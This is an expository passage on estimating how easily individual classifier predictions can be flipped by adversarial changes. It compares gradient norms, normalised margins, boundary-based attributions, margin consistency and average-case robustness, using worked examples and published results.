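Gradient-based attributions seem to be better search directions in adversarially trained networks. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, compared the gradient at an input with the gradient at the nearest class-changing point that three strong attacks could find. They used the second gradient to approximate the boundary's normal vector. The shortest path from the input to the boundary runs along the normal at the nearest boundary point.

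Their theoretical argument is that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the gradients at the input and at the nearest boundary point differ by at most λ times the distance between those points. Smoother models have a smaller λ, so their gradients at the input give more information about the boundary.

On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, the average l2 difference between the two gradients was 8.48 for a standard ResNet50. It was 0.41 for a version trained against l2 changes of size 3, and 2.25 and 1.61 for versions trained against l-infinity changes of 4/255 and 8/255.

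These differences depend on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) are 16° apart and differ by 1.41. Dividing both by 20 reduces the difference to 0.07 but leaves the angle at 16°. Adversarial training often makes gradients smaller, so part of the drop from 8.48 to 0.41 may reflect shorter vectors rather than closer alignment. Paiton and colleagues found flatter boundaries after adversarial training, which suggests that alignment also improves, but measuring the improvement would require the angles or the ray distances themselves.

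Wang and colleagues limit their conclusions to gradient-based attributions. The link between C-LIME and SmoothGrad makes it plausible that a smoother boundary would similarly improve LIME with narrow neighbourhoods. SHAP values depend on the baseline as well as the slopes, so a smoother boundary won't necessarily bring their direction closer to the shortest path to it. Even in a linear model, whose boundary is flat, SHAP with the baseline (0, 1) points 53° away from that path.

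### Explanations built from the nearest flip

Wang and colleagues also reverse the procedure, first searching for the nearest flip and then building the attribution from it. Their boundary-based saliency map is the gradient of the predicted class's score at the flip. With more than two classes, this gradient may not be normal to the boundary, because the normal is the gradient of the margin between the two classes that meet there.

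Their second method, boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG), uses the flip as the baseline for integrated gradients, instead of an arbitrary baseline such as a black image. For each feature, it multiplies the difference between the input and the flip by the average slope of the predicted class's score along the line between them. These products add up to the fall in that score from the input to the flip.

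In the linear example, the nearest l2 flip is at (2.04, −0.28), so the features differ from the input by 0.96 and 1.28. Multiplying these differences by the slopes 3 and 4 gives attributions of 2.88 and 5.12, which add up to the margin of 8. The attributions no longer give the best search direction, because they depend on the slopes twice, once directly and once through the position of the flip. A ray along them reaches the boundary at a distance of 1.61, compared with 1.60 along the best direction, the line from the input to the flip.

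Wang and colleagues measured how much of each attribution fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects in the photographs. For the standard ResNet50, the share was 54% for BIG, 50% for ordinary integrated gradients and 55% for SmoothGrad. For the network trained against l2 changes of size 3, the shares were 74%, 65% and 62%, respectively. These results are evidence that BIG highlights the relevant object, but they don't show whether the flip was the nearest one.

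BIG can't reduce the computation needed to find the radius, because it needs a nearby adversarial example before it can start. Its advantage is that the explanation comes with a distance at which the classifier's label is known to change. But if the attack misses a closer adversarial example, the attribution may describe the wrong part of the boundary.

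## The gradient norm as a fragility score

Searching along a ray takes many queries per input, even when a gradient or LIME supplies the direction. The gradient norm avoids this search by using only the length of the gradient. A large norm means that the classifier's output changes quickly near the input, which suggests that the decision is easy to flip. Computing the norm takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while a strong attack can take thousands. The norm is not a distance, so it can only be used to rank inputs.

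### Several gradients with one name

Suppose a two-class network has margin m and gives its predicted class a probability of sigmoid(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.98 at a margin of 4. The slope s is the dual norm of the margin's gradient at the input. For this network, "the gradient norm" could mean the norm of at least four different input gradients.

| Quantity | Norm of its input gradient | Needs the true label |
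|---|---|---|
| Margin | s | no |
| Probability of the predicted class | sigmoid(m) × sigmoid(−m) × s | no |
| Loss on the predicted label | sigmoid(−m) × s | no |
| Loss on the true label, if the prediction is right | sigmoid(−m) × s | yes |
| Loss on the true label, if the prediction is wrong | sigmoid(m) × s | yes |

The loss rows follow from the chain rule. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the label's probability. For the predicted label, it equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), whose derivative with respect to m is −sigmoid(−m). Multiplying the absolute value of this derivative by the slope gives sigmoid(−m) × s. If the prediction is wrong, the true label has probability sigmoid(−m), so the loss on it is log(1 + eᵐ) and the product becomes sigmoid(m) × s.

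Some papers use "gradient norm" to mean the norm of the gradient with respect to the network's weights. *GradID* (2025) describes a detector of adversarial inputs, called GradNorm, that uses this norm. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a weight gradient to measure how hard a training example is. In the paper's two-class logistic model, the norm of this gradient for a correctly classified example is sigmoid(−m) times the length of the input. The norm of the input gradient has the same confidence factor, sigmoid(−m), but multiplies it by the slope instead of the length of the input.

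The gradient norm must also be dual to the norm that measures the change, so l-infinity changes require the l1 norm of the gradient, as explained earlier. Suppose two inputs have the same margin, but their margin gradients are (5, 0) and (3, 3). The l2 norms of these gradients are 5 and about 4.24, so the first input is more fragile to l2 changes. Their l1 norms are 5 and 6, so the second is more fragile to l-infinity changes.

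The choice of norm may matter less for image networks. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) found in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the average l1 and l2 norms of the loss gradient were almost exactly proportional across many networks trained on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the slopes of the loss with respect to individual pixels behave like uncorrelated variables of equal variance. The slopes for columns in a table are less likely to meet that condition.

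### Confidence times slope

The loss-gradient norm on the predicted label depends on both the classifier's confidence and the slope of its margin. The three inputs in the table show how this can change a ranking. The first-order radius is the margin divided by its slope.

| Input | Margin | Slope | First-order radius | Loss-gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.378 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.180 |
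| C | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.012 |

The radii give the order B, A, C, from most to least fragile. The slope alone swaps A and C, giving B, C, A, because it ignores how small A's margin is. The loss gradient instead swaps A and B, giving A, B, C, because the classifier's confidence in B lowers B's score more than B's steep slope raises it.

Writing r for the first-order radius m/s, we can rearrange the loss-gradient norm as

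sigmoid(−m) × s = [m × sigmoid(−m)] ÷ r.

The loss-gradient norm is therefore a factor that depends only on the margin, divided by the first-order radius. This factor rises from 0 at a margin of 0 to a peak of about 0.28 at a margin of 1.28, then falls to 0.07 at a margin of 4 and 0.0005 at a margin of 10. Between margins of 0.5 and 3, it varies by less than a factor of two. If two predictions have margins in that range and one first-order radius is at least twice the other, the prediction with the smaller radius therefore has the larger norm, and the norm correctly ranks it as more fragile.

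The order is also correct when all inputs have the same slope or all have the same margin. A loss-gradient norm can therefore rank predictions well on one network and badly on another, depending on how widely the margins and slopes vary and whether they vary together.

The gradient-norm ranking also depends on the scale of the classifier's scores. Rescaling them leaves every decision and radius unchanged but changes the loss, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note for a rescaling of the weights. In the example, rescaling changes the ranking.

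| Scores multiplied by | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 0.177 | B, C, A |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.596 | 0.119 | B, A, C |
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.180 | 0.012 | A, B, C |

The loss gradient ranks inputs by slope at very small scales, because every confidence factor is then close to one half. As the scale becomes very large, the confidence factor dominates and the ranking follows the margin. Halving the scores happens to give the right order here, but finding the best scale in practice would require comparing the rankings with known radii.

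### What the true label reveals

The true-label loss gradient has a factor of sigmoid(m), which is above one half, when the prediction is wrong, and sigmoid(−m), which is below one half, when it is right. For input B, the true-label norm is 9.82 if the prediction is wrong and 0.180 if it is right, although the distance to the boundary is the same in both cases. The norm for a wrong prediction is eᵐ times the norm for a right one, so confident errors stand out most.

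The true-label version of the score is unsuitable for new cases because they have no labels. Using the true label can also make the score seem better at detecting fragile inputs in a test than it is. If researchers count every misclassified input as fragile because its true-class radius is zero, the label helps identify these inputs without any measurement of distance.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured the l1 norm of the true-label loss gradient for image networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. It compared photographs on which a ten-step gradient attack failed with those on which it succeeded.

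| Network | Average norm, attack failed | Average norm, attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 11.78 | 86.82 |
| Swin-B, adversarially trained | 10.96 | 75.90 |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 7.08 | 75.64 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| Swin-B, standard | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-L, standard | 285.9 | 2,453 |

Swin-B and Swin-L are two sizes of the Swin Transformer, a network that processes an image as patches. The gaps are weaker evidence that the norm identifies fragile predictions than they appear, because the group averages match the overall averages only if the "succeeded" group also includes photographs that the network misclassified before any attack. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassified 36% of all photographs before any attack, and its "succeeded" group contains 60% of all photographs, so more than half of that group are ordinary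 errors. The same is true of the other two adversarially trained networks.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* shows that the distribution of gradient norms in the adversarially trained Swin Transformer has two separate peaks, with misclassified photographs concentrated at large values. A Swin Transformer trained to have small gradients has no second peak, and many of its errors have low norms. How well the true-label norm reveals errors thus depends on the training method. A cleaner test of fragility would compare only correctly classified photographs, or use the predicted label throughout.

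### Rivals that cancel out

With more than two classes, the loss gradient combines the directions towards all the rival classes. If two rivals lie in opposite directions, their contributions can cancel.

Suppose an input has a single feature x, and three classes have the scores −x, 0.5 and x. At x = 0, the classifier predicts the middle class with a margin of 0.5 over each rival. Moving x by slightly more than 0.5 in either direction flips the decision. At x = 0, the loss gradient is zero because raising x increases one rival's score as much as it lowers the other's. The input therefore counts as perfectly stable under the loss-gradient norm, although its radius is only 0.5. The margin over each rival has a slope of magnitude 1, so dividing the margin by that magnitude gives the correct radius.

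### The normalised margin

The normalised margin, listed above as the first-order radius, is a fairer baseline than the loss-gradient norm. It uses the same two passes through the network and needs no label. It gives A, B and C the values 0.5, 0.4 and 1.2 however the scores are scaled, so the scale needs no tuning. Checking every rival class instead of only the runner-up takes one backward pass per rival.

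The margin should be computed from the raw scores rather than the probabilities. With two classes, the probability of A's predicted class exceeds its rival's by 0.245, and the gradient norm of this difference is 0.470. Dividing the first by the second gives an estimate of 0.52. The same calculation gives 2.7 for B and 40 for C. As with LIME's surrogate distance, the estimates become very large for confident predictions, and B no longer ranks as the most fragile.

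Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive a condition that ties this ratio to the true radius. For a correctly classified input, no change smaller than ε can flip the decision if

(margin − ω(ε)) ÷ dual norm of the margin's gradient ≥ ε.

Here ω(ε) is the largest amount by which a linear approximation can overestimate the margin within a distance ε of any input. For a linear classifier, ω is zero and the condition gives the exact radius. When the boundary is curved, the condition subtracts an allowance for the curvature.

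In the earlier example with the margin 1 − x₁ − 2x₂², the normalised margin at the origin is 1 and the true l2 radius is 0.66. The only nonlinear term is 2x₂², so ω(ε) = 2ε². The condition becomes 1 − 2ε² ≥ ε, which holds up to ε = 0.5, and this is a valid lower bound on the true radius.

Nobody can compute ω exactly for a real network. Finlay and Oberman estimate it from the largest errors in a sample, and they acknowledge that the result is only a heuristic measure of robustness. Using a single ω for all inputs has the same weakness as using a single Lipschitz constant, since one bad region lowers the bound everywhere.

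### Evidence from comparing networks

Much of the evidence for gradient norms compares whole networks rather than predictions within one network. The theory behind these comparisons starts with a first-order approximation by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who show that a change of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then ask how the norm depends on the number of features d. Before training, software usually gives the weights a typical size of about 1/√d, so that signals keep the same strength from layer to layer. A network with a single neuron then has d slopes of about 1/√d each, and their l1 norm is about √d. They prove that the norm grows at the same rate at initialisation for a wide class of deep ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture. Earlier work had predicted growth in proportion to d because it did not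 account for weights shrinking as the number of inputs grows.

To test whether this holds in trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. The largest version has 64 times as many features but no new information. The average l1 gradient norm rose in line with √d and the networks became more vulnerable, while their accuracy stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training weakened the dependence on d and eventually removed it. This effect makes raw norms misleading for comparing networks that take images of different sizes, but it does not alter a ranking of one network's predictions, because d is the same for every input.

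In another experiment, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of adversarial training and gradient penalty, each at several strengths. They plotted each network's average loss-gradient norm against the share of its predictions that an attack could change when allowed to alter each pixel by 0.5% of its range. The points fell almost on a single curve, whatever the training method.

That is good evidence that the average gradient norm explains much of the difference in vulnerability between networks. It is weaker evidence about individual predictions, because the average can track vulnerability across networks even if the norm ranks inputs poorly within each one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that, during training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. A fragility threshold chosen on training data would therefore flag too many new cases.

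Penalising the gradient norm during training tests cause and effect more directly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer on only unaltered photographs to keep both its loss and the l1 norm of its loss gradient small. Under AutoAttack with l-infinity changes of up to 4/255, it classified 51.58% of photographs correctly, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. Small gradients at the original photographs therefore accompanied protection against changes of this size.

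The result depended on the activation functions, which transform each neuron's output. In a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, the gradient penalty gave 6.8% accuracy under attack and reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs to 17%. With GeLUs, which curve smoothly where a ReLU has a corner, the figures were 30% and 60%. Adversarial training gave similar accuracy under attack with ReLUs and GeLUs, at 31.6% and 32.6%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues say the penalty did worse with ReLUs because the corners make it hard to minimise by gradient descent.

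A network trained to align its gradients with the edges of objects, without a penalty on the gradient norm, reached 35% accuracy under AutoAttack. Methods that do not target the norm directly can therefore also improve robustness.

### Counting the zeros in a clipped gradient

*Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability* (Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues, 2025) ranks individual inputs by clipping the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and recording the percentage of its components that are zero. Inputs with few zeros tended to be more vulnerable. On average across the study's datasets, the inputs with the lowest percentages were 34.5% more susceptible to attack than randomly selected ones.

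A linear model suggests why counting zeros could work. Suppose the margin's gradient is (3, 0.4, 0.05) for every input, and clipping sets every component of the loss gradient smaller than 0.01 to zero. At a margin of 0.5, the loss gradient on the predicted label is about (1.13, 0.15, 0.02), and clipping removes none of its components. At a margin of 4, it is about (0.054, 0.007, 0.001), and clipping removes two. The percentage of zeros rises with the margin, which in this model ranks inputs in the same order as the radius.

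The zero count is coarser than the norm, since all inputs with the same number of zeros tie. Like the norm, it also mixes confidence with slope. But the ranking transferred between networks with different architectures, which is useful when an attacker or auditor cannot get gradients from the target network. Karunanayake and colleagues used the count to choose inputs for query-based attacks. Their method outperformed conventional query-based attacks by 30.4% on average, and attacks built on a substitute network by 44.9%.

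Query-based attacks don't follow the target's gradients, so the zero count's success there can't be explained by gradient attacks stalling on inputs with vanishing gradients alone. However, random selection is a weak baseline. Comparing the zero count with the margin and the normalised margin on the same inputs would show whether it adds information beyond theirs.

### Saturation

A classifier is saturated at an input when its probability is so close to 1 that it barely changes when the input does. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) attributes vanishingly small gradients to saturation far from the decision boundary. If distance from the boundary causes the saturation, a small loss-gradient norm correctly indicates a stable prediction.

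A steep margin can also cause saturation close to the boundary. If we add an input D with a margin of 20 and a slope of 100 to the earlier example, its first-order radius is 0.2, the smallest of the four, but its loss-gradient norm is only about 0.0000002. The score therefore ranks D as the most stable of the four inputs, even though it is the most fragile.

The ImageNet study may include real cases of this among its results for the standard ResNet-50. The ten-step attack failed on about 25 of the 10,000 photographs (0.25%), and their average gradient norm was 0.030, compared with 3,021 for the rest. AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to zero, so these photographs were probably fragile too. The loss around them may have been so flat that the ten-step attack could not find a useful direction.

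Rounding makes saturation worse. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of a margin above about 17 rounds to exactly 1. In a two-class network with a single output, the computed loss gradient is then zero, so all such predictions get the same gradient-norm score. The normalised margin still distinguishes them, because the gradient of the margin does not pass through the sigmoid.

Saturation also affects scores of training difficulty. Lee and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasingly large adversarial changes and measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the correct label. This distance, which approximates the weight-gradient norm, rose sharply for the 10,000 hardest images but hardly changed for the 10,000 easiest, whose predictions were already saturated.

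### Masked gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients no longer help find adversarial examples that still exist nearby. It can make the gradient norm too small or too large.

Raising the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the network turns them into probabilities, is an easy way to shrink the loss gradient. Finlay and Oberman point out that it also pushes the probabilities towards equality, so the gap an attacker has to close shrinks too. The decision boundary does not move, so the lower gradient norm does not mean the network is more stable. This is another reason to divide the margin by its own gradient.

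Dividing the margin by the gradient norm does not give a reliable estimate of the adversarial radius when the slope changes abruptly. Finlay and Oberman warn that in a ReLU network the loss can rise quickly just beyond a region where the gradient is small. Suppose the margin starts at 1, falls by 0.1 per unit of distance until a corner at a distance of 0.1, and then falls by 10 per unit. The decision flips at a distance of about 0.2, but the normalised margin is 1/0.1 = 10, about fifty times too large.

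Gradient masking can also produce large gradients. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested defences for CIFAR-10 networks and tracked the loss along the gradient direction. In masked networks, the loss rose sharply near the input and then quickly fell. Gomes therefore proposed the average norm of the loss gradient as a measure of masking, with larger norms indicating a less linear loss and less informative gradients.

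One network trained on FGSM examples with changes of 16/255 classified 71% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy rose to 77% under an FGSM attack with changes of 8/255 but was 0% under AutoAttack. A network trained with a multi-step attack at 8/255 had only 35% accuracy under FGSM but still had 27.5% under AutoAttack. A large gradient norm in the first network is reasonable evidence that its predictions are fragile.

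Small margins can also indicate that a classifier is less robust than it looks. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that give extra weight to training images near the decision boundary. Most of these methods looked more robust than ordinary adversarial training against a multi-step gradient attack, but were less robust against AutoAttack. The classifiers they produced had margins bunched near zero, even on images that ordinary adversarial training had handled easily. Kanai and colleagues add that margins must be interpreted together with Lipschitz constants.

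Several checks can expose masking before anyone relies on a gradient-based ranking. Gomes compares single-step with multi-step attacks, and gradient attacks with query-only attacks. If the gradients are informative, a query-only attack should not beat a gradient attack. To check a ranking, one could run HopSkipJump on a small random sample and see whether it finds flips much closer than the normalised margin predicts.

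Second-order information may help where curvature is the problem. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) describes an extension of CLEVER that adds local curvature to its estimate of the steepest slope. It adapts this extension to attacks that hide people from object detectors and uses the score to predict how much computation an attack will need. It does not present the score as a certified radius.

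### Tree ensembles

The gradient norm is useless as a fragility score for tree ensembles, both boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, and random forests, which average them. The output is flat between splits, so predictions get a norm of zero, and the normalised margin divides by zero. All predictions therefore tie when ranked by norm, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Estimating the gradient from queries may not solve this. The ZOO attack (zeroth-order optimisation) moves one feature by a small step and divides the change in the loss by the step size. If the step doesn't cross a split, the estimate is zero.

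*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead an assessment. They trained random forests and XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, on four security datasets and compared ZOO with HopSkipJump and Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that increase the loss. Their robustness index is the classifier's accuracy under attack, averaged over permitted l-infinity changes from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The table gives the index for XGBoost.

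| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (web addresses) | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost looked almost invulnerable under ZOO, but Square Attack cut its average accuracy to about 0.36. ZOO's failure was not due to a lack of queries, since with 48 features it used 980 for each size of change, compared with 150 for Square Attack. Increasing ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 also left the index on the phishing data unchanged.

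ZOO worked better on random forests than on XGBoost. Its index for the forests ranged from 0.654 to 0.915, though Square Attack still found more errors on every dataset. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute ZOO's better results to the averaging of many trees, which smooths the output. On two of the datasets, the forests' trees could also grow twice as deep as XGBoost's, so there may have been more splits for a small step to cross.

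Rajhans and Khawarev retrained XGBoost after adding Square Attack examples to its phishing training data. Its index rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO. Someone comparing the two models with ZOO alone would have preferred the original, which was more vulnerable to Square Attack.

These figures come from single runs on 300 test records, or 120 for HopSkipJump, so small differences mean little. The attacks also ignored which combinations of features are possible, so some flips involve records that could not exist. Neither limitation plausibly explains a gap of 0.6 on the phishing data. The index describes whole models, but steps that cross no split affect a norm computed for each prediction in the same way.

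Measuring slopes over a wider neighbourhood, as C-LIME does, gives trees a usable score. Suppose a tree's margin is 1 and drops to −1 at a split 0.1 away. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, the fitted slope is about 4.8, and dividing the margin by this slope gives an estimated radius of 0.21, about twice the true value. Raising the standard deviation to 1 gives an estimate of 1.26, while lowering it to 0.01 makes the slope practically zero. The score depends on the chosen noise width, as do C-LIME's search directions.

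## Which fragile predictions a small radius picks out

If a photograph has a minimal l-infinity radius of 3/255, some change barely larger than 3/255 per pixel flips the decision. We don't know from this whether random noise of that size would flip it, whether a blurred copy would get the same label, or whether the label is right. People call predictions "fragile" in all of these senses, and a score that predicts one kind of failure may be useless for another.

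No change smaller than the radius can flip a decision, whatever its cause, so a large radius also protects against small random noise. But blur and changes in lighting often alter pixels by much more than the radius, where the guarantee no longer applies. Rewording a sentence replaces whole words, so it has no obvious l_p size to compare with a radius. The radius alone also can't be used to determine whether a prediction is wrong because, as Ngnawé and colleagues point out, an input near the boundary could lie on either side of it.

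### Testing a radius against its own attack

Suppose researchers measure each prediction's radius with an attack and label the prediction fragile if that radius is at most 8/255. The measured radius will then detect fragile predictions with an AUROC of 1, because the label is computed from the radius. The AUROC would still be 1 if the attack had missed half of the flips.

Using a second attack only partly solves the problem, because two gradient attacks can both stall where the loss is flat. Their agreement then makes fragile predictions look stable.

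An independent test fixes the kind and size of change in advance and finds the flips with a method other than the one used to compute the radius. For adversarial flips, this could be a longer attack of a different type, checked with a query-only attack or a verifier. Testing for flips under noise and corruption means running the classifier on altered copies of the input, and testing for errors requires true labels. The test should also include the margin or the classifier's confidence as a baseline, since either takes only one forward pass.

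### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues avoid this circularity by using an attack to label inputs as fragile or stable, then scoring them by the margin, which takes a single forward pass to compute. They call a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the smaller radius also has the smaller margin. The margin separates fragile from stable inputs perfectly at every size of change if and only if the model is margin-consistent.

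To prove this, we first assume that the two orders agree. The margin of the fragile input with the largest radius then works as the threshold, because every other fragile input has a margin no larger than this and every stable input has a larger one. If the orders disagree, some input x₁ has a larger radius than another input x₂ but not a larger margin. When the size limit equals the radius of x₂, x₂ is fragile and x₁ is not, but any margin threshold that includes x₂ also includes x₁.

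The tests covered 32 adversarially trained networks, with l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. The table's last column gives the share of stable inputs that the margin wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the fragile ones.

| Networks | Kendall correlation with the radius | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 CIFAR-10 networks | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.930 to 0.979 | 13% to 33% |
| 13 CIFAR-100 networks | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.944 to 0.980 | 12% to 30% |
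| DI0 (CIFAR-10) | 0.28 | 0.675 | 83% |
| XU80 (CIFAR-10) | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83% |

A Kendall correlation of 0.75 means that the margin and the radius rank about 87% of pairs in the same order. For DI0, the figure is only 64%.

Weak defences don't explain the two failures. XU80 still classifies 64% of images correctly under attack, more than most of the other networks, and Ngnawé and colleagues found no link between a network's robust accuracy and the strength of the correlation. Both networks were trained with methods designed to enlarge the radius directly, which may have disturbed its usual relation to the margin. But a network trained for l2 changes with one of these methods had a correlation of 0.66, so this can't be the whole explanation.

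A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee margin consistency either. If the margin can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, inputs with radii of 0.1 and 0.3 can have margins of up to 1 and 3. Margins of 0.9 and 0.5 are within these limits, but they give the input with the smaller radius the larger margin. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when the network's layers scale distances to the boundary by roughly the same factor for every input.

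For the two failing networks, they trained a small additional network on 5,000 images with measured radii to predict the radius from the last hidden layer's features. The correlation rose to 0.57 for DI0 and 0.62 for XU80, and the AUROC rose to 0.885 and 0.937. The features therefore contained information about the radius that the margin did not reflect.

The method also reduces the computation needed to estimate how many predictions are robust. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random images, chose the margin threshold that best matched the results, and applied it to all 10,000 test images. The estimates were accurate for the margin-consistent networks but not for DI0 and XU80. The same few hundred attacks show whether a network is margin-consistent, which is worth checking before relying on the margin.

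*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) applies the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours. Like Ngnawé and colleagues, it warns that the radius means little in networks without adversarial training.

### Networks in which almost every prediction is fragile

In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) attacked four standard ImageNet networks with l-infinity changes of up to 4/255. A 20-step attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of the images for each network, so a radius cutoff of 4/255 would barely separate fragile predictions from stable ones.

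In networks without adversarial training, the radii still differ, and a smaller size limit again gives a mixture of fragile and stable predictions. For this reason, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose limits of 0.25 in l2 and 0.375/255 in l-infinity in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. However, ordinary image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, so saving the picture rounds away a change of 0.375/255. A small radius may identify the most fragile predictions in these networks, but even the least fragile ones may not withstand changes large enough to matter.

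### Predictions that survive only a short attack

Huang and colleagues studied 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. They trained a linear classifier on top of each and attacked the correctly classified images with l2 changes of up to 0.25, first for 10 steps and then for 200.

For the ViT-B/16 encoder, 60.1% of predictions survived a 10-step attack, but only 8.4% survived a 200-step attack at the same size of change. Most of the predictions that the 10-step attack would label stable were therefore fragile. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2 percentage points. Across all 42 encoders, the share surviving the short attack had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the later loss, so it did not predict which encoders would lose the most.

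To find a better warning, Huang and colleagues measured how each attack lowered the margin. They divided every quantity by L, the largest drop that a linear approximation predicts within the size limit. L equals the limit times the dual norm of the margin's gradient. This gives three numbers for each prediction:

- λ is the margin divided by L, which equals the normalised margin divided by the size limit.
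- κ is the share of the predicted drop that a single gradient step fails to achieve.
- ρ, called drift, is the extra drop that the multi-step attack achieves beyond the single step, divided by L.

The margin left after the attack, also divided by L, is

remaining margin = λ + κ − 1 − ρ,

and the prediction survives if this is positive.

In the earlier curved example, where the margin is 1 − x₁ − 2x₂² and the input is at the origin, a longer attack can change the outcome. With an l2 limit of 0.7, L is 0.7 and λ is 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. A single gradient step lowers the margin by 0.7, so κ is 0 and the prediction doesn't change. Suppose a short attack from a random starting point lowers the margin by 0.9. Then ρ is 0.29, and the remaining margin is 0.14 in units of L. The largest possible drop within the limit is 1.105, so a longer attack can raise ρ to 0.58 and lower the remaining margin to −0.15.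 It flips the prediction by moving along x₂, away from the gradient ray.

Of 21,636 predictions that survived 10 attack steps, 7,896 (36%) flipped within 200 steps. To predict which ones would flip, Huang and colleagues subtracted the remaining margin from the drift, both measured after 10 steps. This score is high if the attack gained a lot from its extra steps and had little margin left to overcome. It separated the predictions that flipped from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.824.

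They also saved the changes that the attacks made to 600 images, 100 on each of six encoders, and measured how far each change had moved off the initial gradient ray. After 10 steps, the median distance from the ray was 0.93 times the size limit for predictions that flipped later, compared with 0.56 for those that did not flip within 200 steps. Drift had a rank correlation of 0.982 with the drop in margin due to leaving the ray, partly because drift is the sum of this drop and a second part, which was small.

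The test is not fully independent, since the short and long attacks use the same algorithm to lower the same margin. Another experiment compared encoders under a different attack, which raises the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size. An encoder's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.833 with the share of predictions it lost between 10 and 100 steps of that attack. This supports using drift as a warning about whole encoders, but the AUROC for individual predictions still comes from the original attack.

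The results may not carry over to adversarially trained networks. Four robust encoders lost no predictions between 10 and 200 steps, mainly because their λ was much larger than their standard counterparts'. Testing whether drift distinguishes their predictions would require a larger size limit.

### Average-case robustness

The radius depends only on the nearest point where the prediction changes, not on how common such points are around the input. In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) compare two inputs that get the same result on a yes-or-no test of adversarial robustness, because both have an adversarial example nearby. Around one input, 99% of the nearby points keep the correct label, while around the other only 1% do.

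Han and colleagues define average-case robustness as the probability that x + ε has the same predicted class as the input x, where ε is random noise. They mostly use normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation σ for every feature.

In a two-class linear classifier, average-case robustness and the l2 radius r rank predictions in the same order. Noise changes the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the share of noisy copies that keep the label is Φ(r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With r = 1.6 and σ = 1, that share is about 94.5%.

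With more classes, the rankings can differ even in a linear model. In the earlier example with the scores −x, 0.5 and x, the input x = 0 has a rival class 0.5 away on each side. With σ = 0.5, 68% of noisy copies keep the label. Removing one rival raises that share to 84% but leaves the radius at 0.5.

Counting noisy copies directly is slow because Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 per image for a stable estimate. Their faster method treats the boundary with each rival class as flat, using the normalised margin for that rival, and computes the probability that the noise crosses none of these boundaries. A more accurate version first averages the margins and gradients over noisy copies, much as SmoothGrad does, and needs only about five copies.

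### A sliver of another class

A curved or irregular boundary can make the two measures disagree much more. Suppose an input lies in a plane, and a strip of another class starts 0.1 to its right. The strip is 0.02 wide and extends far to the right, and every other point has the input's class. The minimal l2 radius is 0.1, but a step of length 1 in a random direction lands in the strip only about once in 300 tries.

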